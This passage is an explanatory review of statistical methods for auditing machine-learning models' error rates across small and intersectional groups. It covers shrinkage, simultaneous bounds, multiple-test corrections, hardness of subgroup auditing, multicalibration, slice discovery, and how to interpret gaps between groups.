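The tester can add other features that may explain errors, such as how often a group's members had been in hospital the year before. The fitting procedure then chooses the effects that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (estimated rate − raw rate)² / variance of the raw rate + *λ* × Σ |effect|

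The first term penalises distance from the raw rates. Dividing by the variance, which is larger for small groups, gives noisy rates less influence. The second term, known as a lasso penalty, penalises the effects themselves and sets many of them to exactly zero, so an effect stays in the model only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The method returns the raw rates unchanged when *λ* is zero and gives every group the same average when *λ* is very large. To choose a value in between, the researchers set aside a tenth of the data, check how well a model fitted to the rest predicts it, and repeat this for each tenth.

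They tested the method on records from 130 US hospitals. They trained a simple model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated its results on the remaining 73,988 admissions as the truth. Then they repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000 admissions and used each to estimate the true rates for all 32 groups. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Older, simpler methods that pull every raw rate towards the average did about equally well, so most of the benefit seems to come from borrowing information across groups rather than from the particular method used.

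*DEPART* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It uses a related statistical model to compare their accuracy across languages, because many combinations of language and benchmark in its data have only one trial.

The regression can also help show whether a problem is specific to a combination of groups. A tester can fit one model with separate effects for race and gender, then another that adds their combination, and check whether the second fits significantly better. If it doesn't, there is no evidence of a problem specific to, for example, Black women beyond those affecting Black people and women in general, but there may be too few data to detect one. When Herlihy and colleagues looked for differences between groups in the share of returning patients whom the model had missed, they found none, but the confidence intervals were very wide. They concluded that the sample was too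 small to tell whether the model served every group equally.

### When borrowing hides a real difference

How much a group's estimate moves depends on the amount of data and on how much groups usually differ. Kawano and colleagues give the formula for a standard model:

estimate = *γ* × raw rate + (1 − *γ*) × rate predicted from other groups

*γ* = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance of the raw rate)

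Suppose true error rates typically differ from the average of 10% by 3 points, a variance of 9. A group of 45 people has a standard error of about 4.5 points, a variance of about 20, so *γ* is 9 / 29, or 0.31. If the group's raw error rate is 25%, the estimate is 10% + 0.31 × 15 points, or about 15%. For a group of 384 people with the same raw rate, the estimate would be about 22%.

The 15% estimate is much better if the 25% was bad luck, but it hides most of the problem if the model really does fail a quarter of this group. A tester with only 45 cases can't tell which is true. The method is accurate on average across groups because most groups resemble the others, but it is less accurate for a small group that doesn't.

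Estimating a group's error rate from other groups can be far off. Gender Shades measured a 34.5% error rate for Face++ on darker-skinned women, but adding the separate effects of gender and skin type, calculated from the other three groups, would have predicted 5.9%. The benchmark had about 270 darker-skinned women, enough for the difference to stand out. With only a handful, a method that borrows from the other groups could have pulled the estimate most of the way down to 5.9%. Structured regression includes a term for the exact combination of gender and skin type, but it needs enough data to keep that term above zero.

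A simulation can make borrowing look safer than it is. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) compares two ways of estimating school test scores for small groups of pupils. In groups of three or fewer, a method that pulled estimates strongly towards the overall mean had an average error of 6.8 points, against 19.3 for a more cautious one. But the simulated groups had true means near the overall mean, so the simulation's design largely determined the result.

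Kawano and colleagues make a similar point about their own model, which assumes that raw rates scatter around the true rates in a bell curve and that groups follow a common pattern. Both assumptions matter most in the smallest groups. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) criticises a fairness measure that handles small groups by mixing a starting assumption into every estimate. When there are many attributes, that assumption determines the result and the data hardly matter.

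Publishing the raw counts next to the adjusted estimates is a sensible precaution, because it lets readers see how much the adjustment changed each group's estimated error rate.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Another approach leaves each raw rate where it is and widens the margins until all of them can be trusted together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, do this with the bootstrap, a technique that estimates how much results vary by drawing new samples from the test data itself. In outline, it works like this:

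1. Compute the gap for every group, meaning its error rate minus the overall rate.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the test data, putting each case back after drawing it, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. Recompute every gap.
3. Note how far each new gap exceeds the original, adjust for group size, and keep only the largest excess across all groups.
4. Repeat many times, and find the value that 95% of these largest excesses stay below.
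5. Subtract that value from every original gap, after reversing the adjustment for size.

The result is a lower bound on every group's gap. Because step 3 keeps the worst case, all the bounds hold at the same time with 95% confidence, however many groups there are. Upper bounds work the same way, and a tester can use them to certify that no group's error rate exceeds the average by more than a given amount.

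The adjustment for size is needed because one more error in a group of three changes the rate by 33 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the largest excess would nearly always come from a tiny group, and every other group would get the same very wide margin. Cherian and Candès scale the margins so that, for groups above a chosen size, they shrink with the square root of the number of cases, as in the ordinary formula. Below that size, halving the group makes the margin four times as wide. In one example they set the threshold at 1% of the data, which would be 44 patients in the intensive-care study. About half of that study's 30 groups would be near or below it.

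They also audited COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, using records of 6,781 defendants in 58 overlapping groups defined by race, gender and age. They wanted to flag groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. Here they used a weaker guarantee, that on average no more than 10% of the flags would be false, because they reasoned that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying a model as fair.

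This method doesn't assume that groups resemble each other, so it can't hide an unusual group by averaging it with others. It does assume that cases are drawn independently from the population of interest, and its guarantees hold exactly only in the limit of very large samples. A small group's margin of error reflects how little data there is, and may be too wide to be useful. The method's main strength is that it can cover very many groups, even infinitely many, which matters when testers search for groups that nobody listed.

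### Correcting for many tests

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence from each test. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a software toolbox for medical imaging that does this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is no real gap. The toolbox estimates it by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the shuffled groups have a gap at least that large.

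The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 180 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05 / 180, or 0.00028. If it is, the next must be below 0.05 / 179, and so on until one fails. The gaps that passed count as significant. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms at or below 5%, even if the tests aren't independent.

Stricter thresholds make real gaps harder to detect. In the earlier example, a group of 45 has a true error rate of 20% when the average is 10%. With a single test, the tester needs 10 errors in the group to declare a gap. Passing the strictest of 180 thresholds takes 14, which lowers the chance of detecting the gap from 41% to 5%.

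Running fewer tests helps. Comparing each of 180 groups with every other would take 16,110 tests. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group once, with people who differ from it on every attribute. For women under 25, the comparison group is everyone who is neither a woman nor under 25. This sharpens the contrast but leaves out young men and older women, so a significant result may reflect gender alone or age alone. Users can also set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine, but both settings exclude the smallest groups.

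Real gaps can still be detected after the correction if every group has enough cases. To test chest X-ray software, Sutariya and Petersen built a set of 1,757 images by drawing up to 35 positive examples of each finding from each of five racial groups. They confirmed an earlier result that the software's rate of wrongly reporting "no finding" for patients with a disease differed by race.

### Too few groups or too little data

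If testers check only broad groups, they can miss harm to people who share two attributes, as the judges did in the General Motors case. If they keep dividing the groups, they run out of data, and they have no statistical basis for deciding where to stop. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, describes this as a choice between splitting groups forever and selecting them arbitrarily.

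Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, treat this as both a moral and a statistical problem. They list requirements for any solution, sketch one based on simple hypothesis tests, and judge it against those requirements, partly with data. Ferrara and colleagues also favour hypothesis tests, because a test requires a larger gap to flag a smaller group, while a fixed limit, such as a maximum gap of 20 points, treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They use the ordinary standard error for large groups and a Bayesian method that doesn't depend on large samples for small ones. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) extends the idea from auditing to training, so that developers don't adjust a model to remove gaps that may be noise.

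A hypothesis test has to start from a presumption, and choosing one is partly a moral decision. Testers usually presume that there is no gap, so a model with a high error rate for a small group will often pass for lack of evidence. They could instead presume that the model is unacceptable for a group until the data show otherwise. If "unacceptable" means an error rate of 15% or more, the model would pass in a group of 45 only with two errors or fewer. A model whose true error rate for the group was 10%, the same as for everyone else, would then pass just 16% of the time. The usual presumption leaves small groups exposed to harm that nobody can prove, but the alternative would block many models that serve them no worse than anyone else. No formula can decide which mistake is worse, because that depends on what the model is for.

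A tester can report one of three results: a gap, no gap larger than a stated size, or too little data to tell. The third result also shows where to collect more data. At an error rate of 10%, another 100 cases would cut the margin of error for a group of 45 from 8.8 percentage points to 4.9, but for a group of 817 only from 2.1 to 1.9. Oversampling small groups is therefore the most direct remedy, but testers can do this only for groups they have already identified.

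## Finding badly served groups that nobody listed in advance

Imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else, so its acceptance rates look like this:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

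A classifier can look fair for each listed group but treat some combination of attributes very unequally. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) calls this "fairness gerrymandering", whether or not anyone intended it. In the paper's example, a tester finds no gap between men and women or between Black people and white people, and so misses the unequal treatment of some combination of race and gender.

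The General Motors case described earlier had the same structure. According to *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024), the judge worried that recognising Black women as a group of their own would lead to a proliferation of protected classes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each one, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible groups. Nobody can check them all by hand, so researchers have written programs that search for the badly served ones.

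### A condition that covers many groups

No classifier that makes mistakes can be fair to every conceivable group, because a critic could always gather up the people it misclassified and call them a group. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can pick out from people's protected attributes. The rule might be a conjunction, such as "female and over 60 and born abroad", or a threshold rule, which adds up a person's attributes with weights and includes everyone whose total exceeds some cutoff. A classifier is fair in their sense if every group in the chosen class meets this condition:

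share of the population in the group × |group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ *γ*

The tester chooses *γ*, the largest violation they will tolerate. In the example, Black women are 25% of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below average, so the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A version for false positives uses false positive rates instead of acceptance rates, and replaces the group's size with the share of the population who are both in the group and truly negative.

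Multiplying each gap by the group's size allows small groups to have much larger gaps. With *γ* = 0.02, the acceptance rate of a group that makes up a quarter of the population can differ from the average by up to 8 points. If the classifier accepts half of all people, no group can be more than 50 points from the average, so any group that makes up 4% of the population or less passes automatically, even if the classifier rejects every member. Hsu and colleagues call the weighting a concession to statistics, since nobody can measure the gap for a tiny group precisely. The weighting also keeps the data requirement manageable, because the number of cases needed to estimate all the weighted gaps at once grows roughly in line with the number of attributes, not the number of groups. The remaining difficulty is the computing time needed to find the worst group.

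### The auditor as a learner

Kearns and colleagues treat the search as a prediction problem. The auditing program sees each person's protected attributes and the classifier's decision, and it looks for a simple rule that predicts the decision from the attributes. In the example, the rule "accepted if a Black man, otherwise rejected" is right about 75% of people, since it is wrong only about white women. When a classifier accepts half of everyone, the accuracy of such a rule depends directly on how unfairly the classifier treats the group:

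accuracy = 50% + 2 × (size of the group × gap)

Black men make up 25% of the population and have a gap of 50 points, so the rule's accuracy is 50% + 2 × 12.5% = 75%. If a group's acceptance rate is below average, the rule predicts rejection for its members instead, and the same formula applies. The most accurate rule therefore identifies the group with the largest weighted gap.

Computer scientists call this kind of prediction problem weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means nobody assumes that any rule in the class fits the data well. "Weak" means the program only has to find a rule that does noticeably better than chance, if one exists. Kearns and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent, so anyone with a fast program for one could use it to solve the other.

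This means that auditing is hard too, because weak agnostic learning is hard even for conjunctions and threshold rules. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve every instance of either problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Assuming that the data are well behaved helps only a little. Hsu and colleagues found an efficient method for attributes that follow a bell curve, but only for groups formed by a flat boundary through the centre of the data. Every such group contains exactly half the population, so the method can't find small groups. They also show that if the boundary can lie anywhere, it is hard even to decide whether a badly treated group exists. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended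 the hardness results to boundaries through the centre. Hsu and colleagues' method can still get within any fixed margin of the worst gap, but no polynomial-time method can do this if the margin must shrink slightly faster than 1/√(log *d*) as the number of attributes *d* grows. The proof assumes, as cryptographers widely believe, that it is hard to tell noisy equations with a hidden solution from random numbers.

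### Why the search often works anyway

These worst-case proofs show that datasets exist on which every fast algorithm would fail, but a bank's or a hospital's data may not be among them. People routinely train accurate classifiers with logistic regression or neural networks on kinds of problems that are intractable in the worst case. The equivalence holds for each data distribution separately, so a method that learns well on a particular dataset can also audit a classifier on it.

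Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which were among the 30% with the most violent crime. They gave the auditor 18 attributes, mostly about race, and let it search all the groups that threshold rules on those attributes could define for the one with the worst false positive gap. Each time it found a bad enough group, the learning program added a penalty for that group and trained again. Most runs settled after several thousand rounds. The resulting models ranged from one with a 21% error rate and no violation the auditor could find to one with a 12% error rate and a violation of 0.025. Always predicting low crime would give a 30% error rate.

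If the low-crime communities in the group were a tenth of all communities, a violation of 0.025 would mean a false positive gap of 25 percentage points. The experiment shows that the search can work, but the researchers measured everything on their training data, so it doesn't show that the fairness would carry over to new communities. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers on four datasets, found that models trained to be fair on single attributes could still be substantially unfair to subgroups, and that the researchers could often reduce this unfairness a lot with a mild loss of accuracy.

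A fast search can find a group that a model treats badly, but it can't prove that no such group exists. If the program reports a group, anyone can confirm the gap by counting. If it reports nothing, it may have missed one. The auditor in these experiments used linear regression as a shortcut, and Hsu and colleagues point out that such shortcuts come with no guarantee.

### Multicalibration

A related idea applies to models that output probabilities. Suppose a lender's model gives everyone in a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average chance of repaying. Its scores are calibrated for the neighbourhood but much too low for the residents who would reliably repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every sufficiently large group that a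 given class of rules can pick out. If a rule in the class identifies the reliable residents, and there are enough of them, their scores must be approximately calibrated too.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a developer can adjust an existing model to meet this requirement with essentially no loss of accuracy, whereas equalizing error rates often makes a model less accurate. But finding the groups that need adjustment is again as hard as weak agnostic learning. Protecting every possible group would require nearly perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample.

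### Searching a table exhaustively

If the data are in a table and the tester only needs to examine combinations of a few attributes, a program can check every combination. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that score people, measuring performance by the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. To save time, the program calculates the worst result that any smaller group within the current one could have. If even that result would not make the list of worst groups, the program skips all of those smaller groups.

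The worst of thousands of groups will look bad partly by chance, so Siegl and colleagues search for badly served groups in one part of the data and test them on another. They compare each group with 1,000 random sets of people that match it in size and share of positive cases, then correct for the number of groups tested.

### Slices in images and text

Photographs and chat messages don't come with labels for age, dialect or lighting. Methods for such data look for slices, which are sets of test cases that share a feature and on which the model does unusually badly. A slice can be a group of people, but it can also be something like "stop signs in snow" or "broccoli on pizza". Participants in one study independently identified the pizza example as a weakness of an object detector.

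Most of the older methods cluster first and look for a description afterwards:

1. Run each test case through a neural network and record its embedding, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar cases.
2. Compress the embeddings, if necessary, because clustering is easier with fewer numbers.
3. Group cases that are close together, taking account of where the model made mistakes.
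4. Show the worst clusters to a person, or to a language model, and ask what the cases have in common.

The methods differ mainly in which embedding they use and how they treat mistakes. Domino uses CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, so it can also retrieve phrases close to each cluster. It favours clusters in which the model under test makes similar mistakes. GEORGE uses the internal representation of the model under test and clusters the cases within each class. Spotlight uses the same representation but looks for dense regions where the model's errors are large. The approach also works on text. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) applies its version to a model that detects toxic comments.

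Clustering can go wrong because an embedding mixes many properties. Two photographs may be close together because of their colours, their subject or the camera angle, and the tester can't easily tell which. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites automatically written slice descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana", which would not help anyone fix a model.

HiBug2 reverses the order and describes every case before looking for slices. A multimodal model, which handles images and text, proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by comparing pairs of photographs. It then chooses possible values for each attribute, called tags, and tags every image. A search program goes through single tags, then pairs, then larger combinations. Adding a tag can only make a slice smaller, so once a combination has fewer than 10 images, the program can ignore everything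 more specific. The program also drops any slice on which the audited model does better than on the broader slice containing it, since the extra tag doesn't help explain the errors. Chen and colleagues report that their search runs 510 times as fast as a naive one.

### A comparison on known slices

To find out whether such methods work, researchers need models whose weaknesses they already know. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, used four image datasets, each with two known slices:

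- **Birds:** the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the known slices are landbirds photographed on water and waterbirds on land.
- **Faces:** the task is to label a person's sex, and the slices are men with blonde hair and women with heavy makeup.
- **Pets:** the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the slices are cats outdoors and dogs indoors.
- **Digits:** the task is to add two handwritten digits. The researchers coloured 90% of the "1, 1" pairs red and made "2, 2" pairs rare, so the slices are the uncoloured "1, 1" pairs and all "2, 2" pairs.

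Their own method, CB-SLICE, works with concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "blonde hair", and then use only those predictions to choose the final label. CB-SLICE looks for the concepts that most affect the output, then clusters the model's errors by its predictions for those concepts.

Two scores measure how well each method recovered the known slices. For Precision@10, the researchers take the ten most typical members of each discovered slice and count how many belong to a given known slice. They match each known slice with the discovered slice that does best on this count and average the results. The purity score then uses the whole of the matched slice instead of its ten most typical members. These are the averages over five runs for one type of concept bottleneck model, with Precision@10 first and purity second:

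| Method | Birds | Faces | Pets | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 78% / 70% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 76% | 95% / 90% |
| Domino | 72% / 17% | 63% / 45% | 70% / 51% | 44% / 20% |
| GEORGE | 22% / 13% | 49% / 17% | 83% / 69% | 17% / 9% |
| HiBug2 | 20% / 25% | 55% / 51% | 60% / 49% | 50% / 56% |
| Spotlight | 5% / 4% | 0% / 9% | 20% / 10% | 5% / 1% |
| K-means | 11% / 3% | 17% / 13% | 21% / 16% | 5% / 8% |

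K-means is a basic clustering method that ignores errors. Domino's result on birds shows why both scores are useful. The ten most typical members of a slice usually showed a clear pattern, but only 17% of the cases in the whole slice fit it.

CB-SLICE did best almost everywhere, and it found problems that the researchers had not planted, such as a tendency to misread a "3" on the right as a "2". But it needs concept labels, and the labels in these datasets gave it a considerable advantage because they included the features that define most of the known slices, such as the background, blonde hair and the colour red. CB-SLICE had to work out which of the available concepts mattered, which is easier than discovering a feature that nobody had labelled. It also can't analyse ordinary neural networks, on which the highest Precision@10 of any method ranged from 53% on birds to 75% on pets.

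### Why benchmark scores are hard to interpret

Rankings change a lot between studies. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which found more of the planted weaknesses in its tests than Domino or Spotlight did. When Yu and colleagues compared four methods on an existing benchmark, PlaneSpot came last on all three types of slice, with a Precision@10 of 18% to 29%, and their own method came first, with 47% to 61%. In all three studies, the researchers' own method came first. This can happen without cheating, because researchers naturally design methods for the problems they later test them on, but it makes the scores a poor guide to performance on a new model.

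Neither score in the CB-SLICE comparison measures how much of a known slice a method found, so a method can score well by finding a small, pure part of it. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on slice discovery for individual objects in images, says researchers usually avoid measuring this because a method may split one known slice in two or merge two into one. The result then depends heavily on the rule for matching the slices a method finds to the known ones.

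Plumb and colleagues measured how many of a model's weaknesses these methods find. They trained models on deliberately mislabelled images so that each model would fail on specific kinds of picture. With simple artificial images of squares and circles, the methods found between 43% and 88% of the weaknesses. With real photographs they found only between 9% and 48%, even under a relaxed standard that counted a weakness as found if slices that were at least half correct covered at least half of it. The methods also did worse when a model had several weaknesses or when a weakness was more specific, such as "elephants with people" instead of "zebras". That is worrying for audits that look for badly served groups of people, because intersectional subgroups are specific by definition and a model may well fail several of them.

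### Slices that mislead

A slice can suggest a false conclusion when the model does well on most other pictures that fit the slice's description. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is correct on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A program that looks for errors may collect the other 10%, and someone who sees only those will conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

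*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this happens. The researchers showed slices from an object detector to 15 computer science students, who wrote down where they thought the model did badly. They then collected new images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. When the students had seen slices from Domino, 73% of these descriptions were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant. The comparison is more trustworthy than most because several of the researchers had helped design PlaneSpot, which did worse than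 Domino.

Students' descriptions of coherent slices were no more likely to be correct than their descriptions of slices overall. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Students also disagreed about what a slice showed. The three students who saw each slice gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of slices and three different descriptions for 30%. A slice is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on new cases.

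Some slices stand out only by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a check for this and try it on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. For each property in a list, such as a test question being long, they calculate how much the error rate differs between questions with and without it. Then they shuffle the labels at random to see how large a difference chance alone produces. A property that stands out must also show a gap of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on a separate set of questions.

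On 160 questions the researchers had written, the check confirmed that the model struggled with those that required looking something up in several tables in a row. Its error rate was 65% on these questions and 7.5% on the others. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool found groups of questions with high error rates, but none of the 48 properties the researchers tested passed the check.

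The benchmark errors could still have had a pattern. In simulations with samples of the same size, the check confirmed a real 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be about 36 points for one benchmark and 46 for the other to have an 80% chance of being confirmed. The check also let some false alarms through. With the second benchmark's settings and no real patterns, it confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of simulated audits. Using 1,000 shuffled properties for comparison instead of 100 lowered this rate to about 4%, and selecting properties with a standard correction for multiple tests instead lowered it to 1.4%.

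### What no search can find

Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to 30% of questions from people with a certain disability and to 5% of questions from everyone else. One user in ten has the disability, but the records don't mention it, and these users write about the same topics in the same way as everyone else. Every topic, dialect and message length will have an error rate of about 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%. No clustering or tagging can separate the two groups, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. If the disability did affect how people wrote, for example through unusual spelling, a search might find that misspelled messages get more bad answers, but someone would still have to work out who was writing them.

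A search over tags can only combine attributes that a person or model included. Similarly, Yu and colleagues note that a benchmark that defines its known slices from existing labels can miss failures those labels don't describe, so a method may score well without showing that it can find anything unexpected.

Badly served groups are even harder to find when they are missing from the test set. If a group makes up one in 1,000 users, a random test set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no one from that group. Even a set of 10,000 will contain only ten on average, the minimum HiBug2 requires before it reports a slice. If testers recruit only their colleagues, as some of the teams described earlier considered doing, a larger sample may not help.

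Chen and colleagues try to get around this by predicting slices that the test set doesn't contain, partly by substituting tags. On some of these slices, the accuracy of the classification models they tested fell by up to 64.6%. But a prediction only suggests where to look, and to check it, testers have to collect new cases or ask a model to write them. Gender Shades needed new cases too, and Buolamwini and Gebru knew which ones to collect because they already suspected that the software might fail for darker-skinned women.

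## What a gap between groups does and does not show

A gap between groups doesn't by itself show that the model is unfair to one of them or that its developers did a poor job, even after a tester has confirmed the gap on new cases and ruled out chance. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor usually performs unequally across groups. A model can also score equally well for every group and still harm one of them, if the test data are wrong in a way the test can't reveal.

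### The best possible predictor

Suppose a patient's risk of an illness depends only on symptoms. Patients with mild symptoms have a 10% chance of being ill, those with moderate symptoms 40% and those with severe symptoms 80%. A model calculates these risks exactly and flags anyone whose risk is above 50%, which means everyone with severe symptoms. Nobody could do better with the same information, because it doesn't show which patients with moderate symptoms are ill.

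Half of group A has mild symptoms and half has severe ones. Half of group B has moderate symptoms and half has severe ones. With 1,000 patients in each group, the results are:

| Group | Symptoms | Ill | Healthy | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mild | 50 | 450 | No |
| A | Severe | 400 | 100 | Yes |
| B | Moderate | 200 | 300 | No |
| B | Severe | 400 | 100 | Yes |

The true positive rate is 400 out of 450 for group A (89%) and 400 out of 600 for group B (67%). The false positive rate is 18% for A and 25% for B, and accuracy is 85% for A and 70% for B. The model does worse for group B on all three measures, although it gives the same result to any two patients with the same symptoms. Its scores are calibrated and its precision is 80% in both groups.

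The gap arises because group B has many patients with a 40% risk, for whom any prediction will often be wrong, while group A has patients with a 10% risk, who are easy to classify. Researchers call this infra-marginality. A group's error rate depends on how far every member's risk is from the threshold, as well as on how the model treats people close to it.

Forcing the rates to be equal would do harm in this case. To reach a true positive rate of 89% in group B, the model would have to flag two-thirds of the moderate patients at random. It would find 133 more ill people but also flag 200 more healthy ones, and the false positive rate would rise to 75%. The model could instead equalize the rates by not flagging a quarter of the severe patients in group A, but this would lower group A's true positive rate to 67% without helping anyone.

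In this example the group with more illness has the lower true positive rate, but the reverse is common. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows that uncertain predictions often give groups with lower average outcomes both lower true positive rates and lower false positive rates, even if the model ignores group membership. For loans, this would mean that reliable borrowers from a group with a lower average repayment rate are less likely to get credit than equally reliable borrowers from another group.

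### Four ways in which groups can differ

Which measures should be equal across groups depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work this out for several cases, four of them simple. In each case, they ask what the best possible model would do with and without knowing each person's group.

In **covariate shift**, as in the example above, people with the same features have the same risk whichever group they belong to, but the groups have different mixes of features. The best model is calibrated within each group, but its error rates will usually differ between groups. Adding the patient's group as an input does not change its predictions, because the symptoms already contain all the relevant information.

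**Outcome shift** means the groups have the same mix of features, but the same features imply different risks. This could happen if one group were more exposed to some cause of the illness that the data don't record. A model without group membership as an input will give both groups a score between their true risks, which will be too low for one and too high for the other. Adding that input fixes calibration but doesn't make the error rates equal.

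**Label shift** means that the illness is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Suppose a certain sign appears in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, whatever their group, and that the illness affects half of the first group and a tenth of the second. A model that flags everyone with the sign has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. But a flagged person has an 89% chance of being ill in the first group and a 47% chance in the second. A model given each person's group can estimate both risks correctly. But if it flags only people whose risk is above 50%, it will flag nobody in the second group, so the true positive rate there falls from 80% to zero, while accuracy rises from 89% to 90%.

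**Presentation shift** means that the illness is equally common in both groups but produces different features, such as different symptoms in women and men. A model that doesn't know the group may be miscalibrated and have unequal error rates. Here too, telling the model the group fixes the calibration but not the unequal error rates.

| Case | Best model that doesn't know the group | Best model that knows the group |
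|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibrated in each group | Calibrated in each group |
| Outcome shift | No guarantee | Calibrated in each group |
| Label shift | Equal true and false positive rates | Calibrated in each group |
| Presentation shift | No guarantee | Calibrated in each group |

The table lists the measures that must be equal across groups. Other measures may happen to be equal, but none of the four cases guarantees equal accuracy. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once, and then the only guarantee is that the best model that takes group membership as an input will be calibrated.

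Label shift is the only case that guarantees equal error rates across groups, and the guarantee holds even for a poor model, as long as the model doesn't use group membership. A gap in error rates would not be surprising under covariate shift. But if a tester expected label shift and finds a gap, the illness, or the way staff record it, must differ between the groups.

### Comparing like with like

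To find out whether different mixes of features explain a gap, Pfohl and colleagues recommend a weighted evaluation alongside the ordinary breakdown by group. It compares each group with the whole population after adjusting the population to resemble the group:

1. Choose a control variable, such as symptoms.
2. For each person in the test, estimate the probability that someone with those symptoms belongs to the group, and use it as that person's weight.
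3. Calculate the weighted average of the model's performance over everyone.
4. Subtract the result from the group's actual performance.

In the example, accuracy is 77.5% overall and 70% for group B. Each person's weight is the share of people with the same symptom level who belong to group B, which is 0 for mild symptoms, 1 for moderate and 0.5 for severe. Half of the weighted population then has moderate symptoms and half has severe symptoms. The model's accuracy on this population is 70%, the same as for group B, so symptoms explain the whole gap.

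Now suppose that severe symptoms indicated a 60% risk in group B and an 80% risk in group A. Accuracy in group B would be 60%, but the weighted figure would be 65%. Symptoms would leave five percentage points of the gap unexplained, and the tester would know that the same symptoms indicate different risks in the two groups.

This procedure tests for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once we know a third, knowing one doesn't help us predict the other. If we control for symptoms and the model sees only symptoms, the procedure tests whether knowing a patient's group further helps predict whether they are ill. If we control for the model's score instead, it tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

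A result of zero doesn't prove the model is good. Suppose the developers had so few moderate patients in their training data that the model wrongly gives them all a risk of 90%. It now flags everyone in group B, and accuracy there falls to 60%. The weighted figure also falls to 60%, so the difference is still zero, although the mistake affects nobody in group A. A simple calibration check would catch this mistake, since only 40% of the patients with a score of 90% are ill. But a badly fitted model can also be calibrated, like the lender's model described earlier that gave a whole neighbourhood its average chance of repaying.

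The test is also of little use when the features are nearly enough to identify a person's group. A model can then behave as if group membership were one of its inputs, and controlling for the features will account for any gap, however the data were produced.

### Simulations and census records

Pfohl and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data for the four cases, two combinations of them, and a case in which the features nearly revealed the group. For each, they simulated data for 70,000 people, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. The results generally matched the predictions. Adding group membership improved the models' probability estimates except under covariate shift and when the features nearly revealed the group. It didn't improve every measure, because the true positive and false positive rates often rose or fell together.

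They then used Californian census survey records from 2013 to 2018, divided into six racial and ethnic groups. One model predicted whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, which was true of 20% of Hispanic people and 50% of white people in the data. Another predicted whether someone on a low income had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity improved the income predictions only a little, and the other features explained much of the difference in performance between groups. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other features generally didn't explain the differences.

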